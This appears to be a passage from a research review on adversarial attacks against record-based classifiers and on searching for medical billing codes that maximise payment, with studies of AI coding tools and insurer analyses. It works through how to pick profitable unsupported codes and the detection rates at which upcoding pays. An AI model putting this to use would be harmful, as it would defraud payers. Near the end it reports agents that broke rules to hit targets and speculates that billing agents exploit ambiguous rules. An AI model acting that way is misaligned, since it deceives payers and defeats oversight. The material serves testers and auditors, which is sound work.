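On health records, four methods reached the same success rate, so the bandit search saved time but didn't succeed more often. FSGS did worst although it tried the most combinations, possibly because the researchers stopped every attack after 1,000 seconds. On intrusion reports, FEAT clearly did best. The query counts need some caution because FEAT averaged 111 queries on reports where a single entry has 1,103 possible replacements. It can't have tried every replacement, although its published cost formula implies that it does. It probably used the gradient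 to choose which ones to try.

### Finding the cheapest successful change

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) represents an attack as a route through a graph. Each point is a record, and an arrow leads from one record to another if the attacker can turn the first into the second with one permitted change. Each arrow is labelled with the cost of its change, and the cost of an attack is the sum along its route. The graph leaves out impossible records, so every attack the search finds is feasible.

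The simplest method is uniform-cost search, which always examines the cheapest unexamined record next. Suppose A and B cost $50 each and C costs $10. The search looks at C, then A, then B, then the two $60 combinations that include C, and finally A with B at $100, which succeeds. It keeps A and B even though neither achieves anything alone, so it finds the pair that greedy search misses. Since it examines records in order of cost, the first success is also the cheapest. However, it may have to examine many records. If all changes to the 20-code record cost the same, the search must examine 200 single changes and 19,000 pairs before it reaches any group of three.

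A* search reduces the work by always examining next the record with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. The first success is certain to have the lowest possible cost if the estimate is admissible, meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining cost.

Kulynych and colleagues obtain such an estimate by asking how far the record is from the model's decision boundary if fractional codes were allowed. Real codes give the attacker fewer options, so the true cost can't be lower. For a linear model f(x) = w·x + b with its boundary at zero, the distance is

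r(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖*

where ‖w‖* is a measure of the size of the weights that matches the way the graph measures cost. Imagine that no weight is larger than 1 and a record scores 3 above the boundary. Swapping one code for another removes one weight and adds another, so it can lower the score by at most 2, and the attacker needs at least 1.5 swaps. Suppose one swap brings the score down to 1.2 and another only to 2.6. The estimated totals are 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 swaps and 1 + 1.3 = 2.3, so A* continues from the first.

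The guarantee in this form requires full knowledge of the model and costs that match a mathematical distance. It is practical for linear models because the distance formula is exact and quick to compute. For other models, a tester needs a proven lower bound on the distance, which can be slow to compute. A linear approximation is faster but may overestimate the distance, in which case the first success found might not have the lowest cost.

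Kulynych and colleagues tested the method on a linear model that detected automated Twitter accounts with 88 percent accuracy. They divided each numeric field into 20 ranges and let the attacker move one range at a time. For 41 accounts that the model had identified as bots, the smallest successful attack took an average of 2.2 changes, or 3.9 if the attacker wanted the account classified as human with at least 75 percent confidence. For some accounts, the smallest attack was 26 times as large as the distance calculated with fractional changes allowed. A tester who measured only that distance would have concluded that the model was much easier to fool than it was.

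The search can also account for prices. The researchers assumed $2 for a ghost-written tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet, and allowed only increases. Uniform-cost search found an attack for 70 percent of the accounts, at an average of $35.70 and a maximum of $281.60. For the other 30 percent, no combination of these purchases worked. This is much stronger evidence than a failed greedy search, but it covers only the changes in the graph, so an attacker who can make changes the tester left out may find a cheaper attack.

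Weaker searches did surprisingly well. Multiplying the estimate by a number ε makes A* faster, and the cost of the attack it finds is at most ε times the minimum. With ε = 5, the search ran about a thousand times faster, and every attack that only had to flip the decision still had the lowest possible cost. The same was true of hill climbing, a greedy search that keeps only the best record at each step. These results are encouraging for testers with large models, although a linear model is an easy case because the contributions of separate fields add up.

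Between 38 and 74 percent of the minimal attacks also worked against four other models the researchers had trained on the same data. When the attacks aimed for 75 percent confidence, the figure rose to between 84 and 100 percent. A minimal attack stops just past one model's boundary, while larger changes make the account more likely to pass as genuinely human with any model.

### Attacks on models that read diagnosis histories

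Several groups have attacked models that predict illness from a patient's past diagnoses. These models do not decide claims, and a hospital has no obvious reason to make a patient look less likely to develop heart failure. The experiments are therefore evidence of how models respond to changed codes, but they do not show that anyone manipulates claims this way.

Early work used the attacks to study the models. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a network that predicted deaths in hospital from measurements over time. Their method penalised the total size of the changes, which pushed most of them to zero. The few remaining changes showed which measurements staff should take most care to record correctly. Sun and colleagues preferred a few focused changes because altering many entries can give the patient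 a disease that nothing else in the record supports. *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) introduced LAVA, which uses the model's internals to select a small number of influential entries. LAVA reduced a model's area under the precision–recall curve, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, from 0.5 to 0.08.

Ye and colleagues designed MedAttacker for an attacker who sees only the model's scores. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and increasingly chooses those that earn high rewards.

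1. Run the model on the history up to each visit, with and without that visit, to see how much the visit contributes. Remove each code in turn to see how much it contributes.
2. Turn these contributions into probabilities. Draw a visit, then a code within it.
3. Try up to ten substitutes from the same category of the ICD disease classification, and keep the one that moves the score furthest.
4. Continue until the prediction flips or the budget runs out. Then raise the probabilities of choices that led to large rewards, and try again.

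Drawing codes at random gives the program a chance to find combinations that a greedy search would miss. Suppose it draws A and then B. The program credits each choice with the rewards that follow it, discounted by 5 percent per step, so A is credited with 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, although adding it had no immediate effect. Choosing C and then A yields only 0.1. In later attempts the program becomes more likely to start with A. But codes that have little effect alone may start with low probabilities, so the program could need many attempts to draw the pair.

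Ye and colleagues used three sets of insurance claims, covering 12,320 patients for heart failure, 11,240 for kidney disease and 9,540 for dementia. A quarter of the patients in each set had the disease. Patients averaged about 40 visits, with four or five codes per visit. The attack could change five codes, chosen from at most 20 visits. Assuming four codes per visit and ten possible substitutes for each code, there are about 2.4 trillion possible combinations.

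The table shows the percentage of test patients whose prediction each method flipped, averaged over three neural networks. PWWS and RL-Attack are text attacks: PWWS ranks words by their effect on the score, and RL-Attack uses reinforcement learning.

| Method | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| RL-Attack | 9.3 | 11.4 | 10.8 |
| PWWS | 10.5 | 14.3 | 14.9 |
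| MedAttacker | 11.8 | 14.6 | 15.3 |

MedAttacker had the highest average on every dataset, but its lead over PWWS was small. On kidney disease, the lead was fewer than four patients per network out of 1,686. Ye and colleagues also removed parts of MedAttacker to see which mattered. On heart failure, the full method succeeded against the HiTANet network for 23.1 percent of patients. Picking substitutes at random reduced this to 18.0 percent, while starting from equal probabilities reduced it only to 22.2 percent. This suggests that the most valuable part was the ordinary greedy step of trying the substitutes and keeping the best.

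Access to the model's internals did not consistently help. Against the Retain network, LAVA, which had this access, did better than MedAttacker on heart failure (12.3 percent to 9.0) and kidney disease (10.9 to 8.8), but worse on dementia (11.4 to 14.7). Ye and colleagues suggest that the smaller dementia dataset produced a model with misleading gradients.

Giving the attacker more freedom made a larger difference. Against HiTANet, raising the budget from five changes to 15 increased the success rate from 23.1 to 30.5 percent. Keeping the budget at five but letting the attacker choose from 40 visits instead of 20 increased the rate to 31.3 percent. The number of fields an attacker can reach therefore deserves as much of a tester's attention as the number of changes.

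FEAT succeeded on 94 percent of heart failure records and MedAttacker on about 12 percent. The studies used different patients and models, and FEAT had access to gradients. But FSGS, which uses only the model's scores, reached 84 percent in Bao and colleagues' experiment. A more likely reason for the gap is that Bao and colleagues' attacks could reach up to 200 visits and did not have to stay within a disease category. Success rates from different papers are weak evidence of which search is better unless the permitted changes are the same.

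Ye and colleagues recommend building models on the Transformer, a common type of neural network, because MedAttacker succeeded against SAnD, a Transformer model, for less than 5 percent of patients in the heart failure and dementia tests. But their kidney results count against this advice, since MedAttacker succeeded for 12.9 percent of patients with SAnD and only 8.8 percent with Retain, which uses an older recurrent design.

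Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues returned to greedy search but gave it a sense of clinical plausibility. Their target was a set of four models that predict how long a patient has before an acute kidney injury, trained on hospital records. The program scores every possible removal and addition once, at the start, by

change in prediction × e^(λ × similarity)

where a separate network judges how similar the altered history is to the original and λ sets how much that counts. It then makes the changes in order of score, checks whether replacing a code works better than removing it, and gives up if similarity falls below 0.90. An attack takes about 18 seconds.

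They measured the damage with the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order. Random ordering gives 0.5. Attacking all 3,549 patients in the test reduced the index for a model called DeepSurv from 0.69 to 0.06, while random changes reduced it to 0.56. An index near zero means the model ranked almost every pair backwards. For this attack, the attacker had to know the patients' real outcomes and alter everyone's history. The result also depended on patients who had not had a kidney injury by the end of the study. Among those who had, DeepSurv's index fell only from 0.55 to 0.41.

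As with the attacks on loan models, some of these successes may not be mistakes by the model, because the edits can change the patient's condition. The program added a heart attack more often than any other diagnosis, in 12.4 percent of attacks, and Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues cite research finding that a heart attack multiplies the risk of acute kidney injury by 2.6. MedAttacker's substitutions can also change the condition. In one example, three substitutions lowered a patient's predicted risk of heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33. One of them replaced lower back pain with a disorder of the neck, which the same-category rule allows.

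### When the attacker sees only a decision

Almost all of these searches use a numerical score after every trial. If they received only a decision, they would have much less information to guide them. In the example with A, B and C, every attempt except A with B would return the same rejection, so greedy search would have no basis for choosing C or any other option. Bao and colleagues left this setting to future work.

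Other researchers have since applied decision-only attacks to tabular data. Dyrmishi and colleagues list versions of Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump that a 2021 study adapted to financial data. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) presents a new decision-only attack for records that mix numbers and categories, and reports that it is effective with few queries. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to attack credit card fraud detection, with the attacker learning from which payments go through. It leaves out categorical variables and the delay when people review transactions. An attack on a claims model would have to deal with both, since claims consist largely of categories and a decision can take weeks.

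## Searching for the combination that pays most

A provider with a copy of the payment formula can look for profitable codes without fooling any model. The task is to choose the set of codes S that maximises

P(S) − C(S) − L(S), subject to S satisfying T

Here P is the payment, C is the cost of preparing the claim, L is the expected penalty, and T is the set of validity constraints from the threat model.

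An attack on a classifier can stop once the decision flips, but a search for the highest payment continues as long as another set of codes would pay more. Retraining does not solve this, because the payment formula works as designed even when a claim lists a false code. The payer has to change the prices or check the codes. The provider can run the search on its own computer and submit only the claim that would pay most.

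### One decisive code or many small ones

In a tiered system such as Medicare's hospital payment groups, a secondary code matters only if it moves the stay to another tier. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a paper on training a language model to assign these groups from clinical notes, writes the group g as

g = f(w_d, w_p, CC, MCC)

where w_d is the principal diagnosis, w_p is the main procedure, and the last two terms record whether the claim has an ordinary or a major complication. Once the diagnosis and procedure are fixed, a list of 24 secondary codes affects the payment only through two yes-or-no answers. A search therefore needs to find just one code of the highest class that counts.

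Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, tested how often a single code determines a claim's payment group. They chose 20 diagnoses that tend to appear on expensive stays at a Boston hospital or that combine cost with frequency. They removed each one from every claim that listed it as a secondary diagnosis, then ran the claim through Medicare's grouper again. Only six of the 20 ever changed the payment group, so a code's association with expensive stays is a poor guide to whether it affects payment. Removing those six changed the group for 3.6 to 72.7 percent of stays, though the highest figure comes from only 11 stays. One diagnosis typical of very costly stays made no difference in any of 114 cases.

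Redundant codes are a likely reason. Stays in the database had an average of 16 codes, so removing one often leaves another of the same class. If a claim lists D40 and a second major complication, D41, the payment falls only if both are deleted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing codes one at a time misses such joint effects.

Risk adjustment is closer to a sum, so the gains accumulate. With a base rate of $1,000 a month, ten conditions that each add 0.05 to the risk score bring the insurer $6,000 a year, or $600 each. If the conditions don't affect each other's value, the search only has to check whether each one earns more than it costs. Ten conditions then require ten decisions rather than a comparison of all 1,024 possible sets.

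Bonuses for pairs of conditions complicate the search. In the earlier example, the two conditions are worth $3,600 and $2,400 a year separately, but $7,200 together. Suppose that getting the first condition onto the record costs the insurer $3,700 in staff time and expected penalties, and the second costs $3,000. A greedy search would miss this pair because either condition alone loses money, even though the two together bring in $7,200 and cost $6,700.

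Under the additive formula, an insurer can also inflate a score by adding a new condition or replacing a recorded one with a more severe form. *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (2026) describes free software that simulates both. The software starts from combinations of conditions that people aged 65 and over reported in a national health study, where billing incentives had no influence. It then adds upcoding over several years, at a level the user sets, and labels the false entries so researchers can check whether a method of measuring upcoding finds them. The software does not search for the most profitable entries, and a manipulator who did might leave a different pattern.

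### 1,024 sets and three payments

A hypothetical hospital stay has a fixed principal diagnosis and ten optional secondary codes, D71 to D80. D71 to D76 do not affect payment, D77 to D79 are ordinary complications, and D80 is a major one. Each code can be included in the claim or left out, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of codes but only three possible payments.

| Codes on the claim | Number of sets | Payment |
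|---|---|---|
| None of D77 to D80 | 64 | $10,000 |
| At least one of D77 to D79, but not D80 | 448 | $14,000 |
| D80, with or without others | 512 | $20,000 |

Half of the sets, 512 in all, earn the maximum, so finding one takes no skill. Choosing among them is harder. If every code takes some effort to prepare, the set with only D80 takes the least. If a claim with only a major complication would attract an audit, the manipulator might add a few ordinary codes to make it look more typical.

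Suppose the medical record supports D71, D72, D73 and D77. The honest claim pays $14,000. Adding D80, which the record does not support, raises the payment by $6,000 to $20,000.

### When a false code stops paying

Let G be the gain from a false code, F the fine and p the chance of detection. If detection means repaying the gain as well as paying the fine, the expected gain is

(1 − p)G − pF = G − p(G + F)

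With a gain of $6,000, a fine of $18,000 and a 5 percent chance of detection, the provider expects to make 6,000 − 0.05 × 24,000 = $4,800. At 10 percent this falls to $3,600. It reaches zero when

p = G / (G + F) = 6,000 / 24,000 = 25 percent

Preparation costs lower the break-even point a little. If the false code takes $500 of staff time, the gain disappears at about 23 percent.

The chance of detection, p, is smaller than the share of claims that the payer audits, because auditors miss some false codes. If they check one claim in ten and recognise half of the false codes, p is 5 percent. At that level of accuracy, the payer would have to audit half of all claims to raise p to 25 percent. It could instead raise the fine, but with p at 5 percent the fine would have to be $114,000, or 19 times the gain. Repayment without a fine never deters a provider that cares only about money, because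 the provider keeps the gain whenever the payer misses the code and loses nothing when the payer finds it.

A profitable false code can become unprofitable if the payer follows up on what an audit finds. Suppose a hospital falsely adds D80 to 100 stays, each with an independent 5 percent chance of detection. If the payer treats every stay separately, the hospital's expected gain is $480,000. But the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent, so if one detection leads the payer to examine all 100 stays, the hospital will almost certainly repay $600,000 and owe $1.8 million in fines. This matters for automated search because software that finds a profitable code can apply it to every suitable patient, which increases both the potential gain and the chance that the payer discovers the scheme.

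The calculation assumes a provider that weighs only money and knows p. Real coders may refuse to enter a false code at any price, or may misjudge the risk. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, include reluctance in a simulated hospital called Medi-Sim. For each payment group that pays more than the patient's true one, the simulated coder calculates

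score = a × ΔR − p × λ × ΔR − e × Δc

ΔR is the added payment and Δc is how far the claim exaggerates the patient's complexity. The other terms are the staff's sensitivity to money (a), the chance of an audit (p), the penalty as a multiple of the added payment (λ), and ethical reluctance (e). The chance of an audit depends on Δc, so the coder may prefer a modest exaggeration to a large one that pays more.

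The upcoding rate rose from about 1 percent to 38 percent as the researchers raised the simulated staff's sensitivity to money from its lowest to its highest setting. More audits reduced the rate, but blocking upcoding more than doubled the simulated clinicians' tendency to favour simple patients over complex ones. Wang and colleagues call this pressure migration, meaning that the incentive remains and affects another decision instead. A payer that measured only coding accuracy would have counted the audits as a success.

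Wang and colleagues also used a language model to search for better hospital rules. The model proposed changes to the code that set staff incentives and the weights in the coder's score, and the simulator tested each version under fixed audit rules. When the goal was profit alone, the search raised the upcoding rate from 75.8 to 80.7 percent but increased the hospital's funds by less than 1 percent. When the goal combined money and reputation and penalised upcoding and unsafe care, the best version had no upcoding and about 75 percent as much money as the profit-seeking hospital.

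The second result came only partly from the search. The best of the starting rules the researchers supplied already produced no upcoding and nearly the same funds. The search improved access, cutting the share of patients turned away from 5.8 to 3.3 percent. When the researchers supplied only neutral starting rules, the search did not find this kind of solution. All the patients were artificial and the clinicians followed fixed formulas, so the experiment is better evidence of how the goal shapes a search than of how real hospitals would respond to audits.

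### Searching only what the record supports

Restricting the search to codes that the record supports makes the difference between complete coding and upcoding precise. If R is the set of those codes, the restricted problem is to maximise payment over subsets S of R.

In the example, R contains D71, D72, D73 and D77, which form 16 sets. Eight pay $10,000 and eight pay $14,000, so the best honest payment is $14,000. Complete coding lists all four codes and earns that amount without a search. No search is needed whenever adding a code can't reduce the payment, because the full list then pays at least as much as any part of it. A tester can run the search with and without the restriction to R to find how much unsupported codes can add. Here the difference between the two maximums is $6,000.

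Billers still have some choice among the conditions in the record. More than one may qualify as the principal diagnosis, and a claim has space for at most 25 diagnosis codes. Gabel, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software*, found 6,493 Medicare stays at the hospitals of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), that had reached this limit. On such claims, billers have to leave out any further diagnoses, and they have a reason to keep the codes that pay.

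Gabel and colleagues used software to look for codes that human coders had missed. They wrote rules that used laboratory results, medication orders and other clinical data to detect 18 conditions that can raise the payment group, and applied the rules to 34,104 stays from 2019. In about a third of the stays, the researchers found signs of a condition without a matching code. Correcting most of these omissions would not have changed the payment, but 1,990 stays, or 5.8 percent, were potentially eligible for a higher group, worth an estimated $22.7 million in total. Moves from an ordinary to a major complication were a minority of the upgrades but accounted for two thirds of the estimated revenue, as a tiered formula would suggest.

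That sum is the value of possible codes that still need checking, not money the hospital was owed. An abnormal laboratory result doesn't justify a billing code unless a clinician also addressed the condition and documented it. The researchers acknowledge that their software could lead to upcoding if nobody reviewed its suggestions. Their estimate also relied on assumed prices, ranging from $7,500 per point of weight for Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, to $20,000 for private insurers.

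The search also covered only changes that would raise payment. Gabel and colleagues report 13,313 cases in which a rule detected a condition that had no code, and 39,943 in which the code was present but the rule detected nothing. They treat the second group as conditions the rules missed, which is plausible because the rules were narrow. Some of those codes may still have lacked support, and the study did not check. A hospital that follows up only the missing codes will raise its payments even if every addition is correct.

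Restricting a search to supported codes requires a person or program to judge what the record supports. Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports*, tested this judgement on 100 reports of brain tumour surgery in Germany, where operation codes largely determine the payment group. They counted a set of codes as optimal if it included everything in the report that could raise revenue and nothing the report did not describe. Professional coders produced an optimal set in 94 percent of cases, a version of ChatGPT specialised for medical coding in 83 percent, and the surgeons in 69 percent.

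When surgeons made errors, they mostly left out a monitoring technique they had used, which cost the hospital money. The software more often chose a wrong procedure code, for example by treating a routine step of the operation as a separate procedure. It also invented codes in 7 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent for GPT-4o, the general model Lehmann and colleagues tested. A validity check would catch the invented codes but not the misused real ones. These models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer errors of both kinds.

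The boundary of R is sometimes unclear even to experts. In *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models*, the Oracle Health paper on doctors' visits, an in-house expert reviewed 117 visits that professional coders had already coded and disagreed with the final billing code on 65 of them (56 percent). The researchers scored their system on exact agreement with the expert, not on revenue, partly because many other factors affect what a provider finally receives.

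When the boundary between two billing codes is unclear, an optimiser can increase payment without using a plainly false code. Suppose 50 of 100 visits could reasonably be billed at either of two levels, which differ by $40. Coders who choose each level half the time bill $1,000 more than coders who always choose the lower one. A program that always chooses the higher level bills $2,000 more than those who always choose the lower one. An auditor who examined the visits one by one could accept every code and miss the pattern.

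### When a hidden model decides as well

A payer's claims model adds uncertainty about whether the provider will receive the payment at all. If q(S) is the chance of approval, and a denied claim earns nothing, the provider maximises

q(S) × P(S) − C(S) − L(S)

Suppose that the payer's model often denies claims with D73, although the patient has that condition, and is suspicious of D80.

| Codes on the claim | Chance of approval | Payment if approved | Expected payment |
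|---|---|---|---|
| D71, D72, D73, D77 | 80% | $14,000 | $11,200 |
| D71, D72, D77 | 95% | $14,000 | $13,300 |
| D71, D72, D77, D80 | 60% | $20,000 | $12,000 |

Adding the false code no longer gives the highest expected payment, even before any penalty is counted. Neither does complete coding, because leaving out D73 adds $2,100 to the expected payment. A claims model that deters upcoding can therefore also reward selective omission. The table overstates the effect somewhat, since a provider can often correct or appeal a denied claim and lose only time and staff wages, not the whole payment.

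The provider doesn't know these percentages and has to estimate them from past decisions. Each decision applies only to the version submitted, so the provider can't see what would have happened if it had left out D73. Missing paperwork or lapsed coverage can also cause a denial, regardless of the codes. With 20 similar claims of each version, the provider would expect four denials with D73 and one without it, a difference that could easily be chance. With 100 of each, it would expect 20 and five, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance. Large hospital groups and billing companies can gather this evidence much faster than a small practice, although the payer may change its model in the meantime.

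Payers sometimes pay a claim at a lower level instead of approving or denying it. According to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop with leaders from hospitals, insurers and government, some insurers now use algorithms to reduce the level of a visit automatically. The algorithms look for high levels that seem inconsistent with the documentation, or compare a provider with others who have similar patients. A provider learns more from a reduced payment than from a denial, because the reduction suggests which level the payer would accept. When the algorithm compares providers, whether a claim succeeds can also depend on how others code. If everyone reports higher levels, the average rises and an inflated claim stands out less.

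Working out how to get claims approved was already expensive before recent AI. In 2019 the *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* put hospitals' spending on this work at up to $99,000 per doctor per year, mostly for teams of human billers. Software can now learn directly from denials. In *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis*, Campos, Martins and colleagues (2026) built a set of AI agents that predict whether a payer will deny a claim, explain the prediction and suggest changes. They trained the prediction model on about 79,000 artificial claims and tested it on about 20,000 others. In the full dataset, 27.4 percent of claims were rejected or only partly paid. When given one denied and one paid claim from the test set, the model assigned the denied claim a higher risk of denial about 90 percent of the time.

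One agent lists the pairs and triples of codes that payers deny most often. In the published example, payers denied 95 percent of the 221 claims with the riskiest triple. Another agent changes a claim and recalculates the risk, which is the basic step of a black-box search. Campos and colleagues used it only for administrative changes, such as obtaining approval before treatment, and the agent's report recommended accurate coding and better documentation. But the method would not prevent a provider from rescoring claims with different codes.

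The example also shows how a model of denials can mislead. The model estimated the claim's risk of denial at 79.8 percent and recommended reducing the processing time from 55 days to a typical length, which it predicted would lower the risk to 7.2 percent. But much of the processing time passes after the provider has submitted the claim, and the program that generated the artificial data was written to link delays to denials. The model had learned that slow claims tend to be denied, which doesn't mean that speeding one up would prevent a denial. Similarly, a combination of codes may have a high denial rate because it tends to appear on expensive claims, in which case removing one of the codes might achieve little.

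### What researchers have tested with AI agents

Few experiments directly test automated billing optimisation. Medi-Sim comes closest, but its language model rewrites a hospital's rules and never reads a patient's chart. Nobody appears to have published a test in which an AI agent receives medical records and a payment formula, chooses the codes, and is rewarded for revenue.

Related work covers parts of the problem. *CHI-Bench* (2026) places AI agents in simulated American providers and insurers, where they request and review approval for treatment, but its tasks do not include choosing billing codes for payment. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies AI agents in financial markets and did not test billing, but it suggests by analogy that providers' agents could learn to exploit ambiguous rules and insurers' agents could learn from the resulting claims to deny more.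 Tests of either side alone would miss this escalation. Several participants at PHTI's workshop described "bot wars" between providers' and insurers' software over approval for treatment, which gives the analogy some anecdotal support.

Research on business agents suggests that the wording of the goal could matter. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents that ran simulated coffee companies and were told simply to maximise income showed no misconduct. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) pressures agents to meet a performance target in 40 scenarios where breaking a legal, ethical or safety rule would help. Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to reach the result and another that only states an ideal figure. Models often broke the rules, then judged their own actions unethical when asked to assess them. A billing test could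 similarly give an agent the same charts with instructions to code accurately, to increase revenue, or to reach a fixed revenue target.

Such a test would need a baseline, because coding software adds wrong codes even when nobody asks it to raise revenue. Chen and colleagues provide one in their comparison of six coding models on the full list of codes. The most accurate model made about 80,000 errors in which it added a code related to a correct one. The researchers divided the codes into four equal groups by how expensive the stays they usually appeared on were. The errors were spread almost evenly, with 24.3 percent in the cheapest group and 25.9 percent in the most expensive. A model trained to match human coders thus showed little preference for expensive codes. An agent that seeks revenue should show more, though the clearest measure would be to run each claim through the grouper with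 and without the unsupported codes and compare the payments.

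## What insurance claims show about code manipulation

In 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of American health insurers, published two analyses that blame AI coding tools for part of the growth in hospital bills. Hospitals dispute both analyses. The insurers hold claims from the years when hospitals adopted the tools, so their data are an obvious place to look for manipulation outside the laboratory.

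A claim shows which codes a hospital reported but not why. If a diagnosis becomes more common on claims while patients' health stays the same, there are at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | What happens | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| More complete recording | The hospital starts listing conditions that it used to overlook | Older charts that show the same conditions without a code |
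| Unsupported diagnoses | The hospital lists conditions that the record doesn't support, by mistake or on purpose | A comparison of claims with charts |
| Deliberate upcoding | Someone knowingly reports unjustified codes for money | Instructions, messages or testimony |
| Adversarial optimisation | A person or program compares possible codes by their effect on payment or approval, and picks the best | Software logs or other traces of the alternatives |

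One hospital can do several of these at once. A program that searches only among codes supported by the patient's record optimises payment without reporting anything false. A tired coder can add an unsupported diagnosis without trying to increase payment.

### The March study: rising complexity

In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed hospital stays of privately insured patients from April 2022 to March 2025. They looked only at payment groups with several severity levels, and called a stay complex if its group reflected an ordinary or major complication. They then separated the tenth of hospitals where the share of complex stays had grown most from the rest.

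| Share of stays that were complex | Spring 2022 | End of 2023 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest-growing 10% of hospitals | 46.8% | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| All other hospitals | 51.2% | 53.5% | 55.4% |

Sorting hospitals by growth produces a gap even when nothing distinguishes them, so the gap doesn't establish Wennberg and colleagues' conclusion that something must be happening in the first group. If the true increase is 5 points everywhere and chance moves each hospital's figure with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the top tenth will appear to grow by about 13 points and the rest by about 4, almost exactly as in the table. A standard deviation of that size is normal for a hospital with 250 such stays a quarter.

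The share in the first group rose fairly steadily from quarter to quarter, which chance alone would not explain, so some of these hospitals probably did change their coding. However, the timing does not fit the AI explanation well, because more than half of the rise came before the end of 2023, and Wennberg and colleagues describe 2022–2023 as the period before significant AI adoption.

To estimate the cost, Wennberg and colleagues compared actual spending with what the insurers would have spent if the mix of complex and simple stays had not changed. For example, if a simple stay cost $10,000 and a complex one $14,000, a rise from 50 to 54 complex stays in every hundred would add $16,000. This calculation attributes all four additional complex stays to coding, even if the hospital admitted sicker patients. They found that inpatient costs per member rose about 9 percent from 2023 to 2024,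 and they attribute about a fifth of that increase to coding.

### Postpartum anaemia and transfusions

The study's main test of whether patients were really sicker uses maternity stays. Heavy bleeding after delivery can cause anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells, which doctors often treat with a blood transfusion. Claims record transfusions reliably. Across all hospitals, the share of maternity stays with this anaemia diagnosis rose from 6.8 to 9.3 percent over the three years, while the share with a transfusion went from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. The increase was concentrated in hospitals where use of the diagnosis had grown by more than 30 percent.

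| Maternity stays | Anaemia, 2022 | Anaemia, 2025 | Transfusion, 2022 | Transfusion, 2025 | Diagnoses per transfusion, 2022 | Diagnoses per transfusion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with growth above 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 5 | 10 |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 7 | 7 |

A diagnosis of postpartum anaemia isn't false just because the patient had no transfusion. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA) objects in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) that doctors manage many cases with iron, medication or observation. Under the rules for reporting secondary diagnoses, a condition can qualify if staff evaluated or monitored it. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* accuses the insurers of misunderstanding those rules.

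Stack's point explains why most patients with the diagnosis had no transfusion, but not why the number of diagnoses per transfusion doubled in one group of hospitals. The last two columns suggest a mixture of causes. In 2022 these hospitals used the diagnosis about half as often as the others and had fewer diagnoses per transfusion, which suggests that they were overlooking cases. If their ratio had matched the other hospitals' in 2025, they would have diagnosed anaemia in about 9 percent of stays, given their transfusion rate. About 5 points of their 8.3-point increase would therefore have brought them level with the other hospitals, and the rest went beyond what those hospitals do. This estimate is rough because the percentages are heavily rounded, and it assumes that the other hospitals coded correctly.

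One insurer also examined charts from a hospital system that was among the largest outliers in the country. The share of the system's maternity stays with the diagnosis had risen from 2.9 percent in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. Working with an obstetrics specialist, the insurer found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases it audited met established clinical criteria for postpartum anaemia.

This audit is the strongest evidence of unsupported diagnoses in the March study. But it covers one system, which the insurer picked because it stood out, and Wennberg and colleagues don't give the number of charts or the criteria. The insurer also had a financial interest in the result. Even a case that fails the clinical criteria may comply with the coding guidelines, which accept a doctor's statement that the patient has the condition. The audit also doesn't show whether a doctor, a coder or a program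 first proposed the diagnosis.

### From $22 million to $2.3 billion

Wennberg and colleagues estimate that the additional anaemia diagnoses cost $22 million over the period they studied. BCBSA's own web article, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, and Becker's Payer Issues' *BCBS study* both give the same sum for a single year. If the single-year figure is right, the annual cost is about three times what the first estimate implies.

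The figures that attracted the most attention are much larger. In a press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher…*, the association estimated that $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending nationwide "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding. Becker's Payer Issues describes both figures as national projections. Neither is a measured cost of AI, and the release does not explain how the researchers arrived at them. The outpatient estimate is more than 70 percent of the total, but Wennberg and colleagues describe analysing only inpatient claims, so it must depend on other data or on an assumption.

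### The September study: $942 million

BCBSA's second analysis, published on September 24, covers later claims and a wider range of care. It compares inpatient billing in 2024 and 2025 with billing in 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). More complex cases added an estimated $942 million to the costs of Blue Cross and Blue Shield companies over the two years. About 70 percent of this, $653 million, came from secondary diagnoses. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add…* (2026) reports that these diagnoses had moved claims into higher-paying categories, and that the researchers used de-identified claims.

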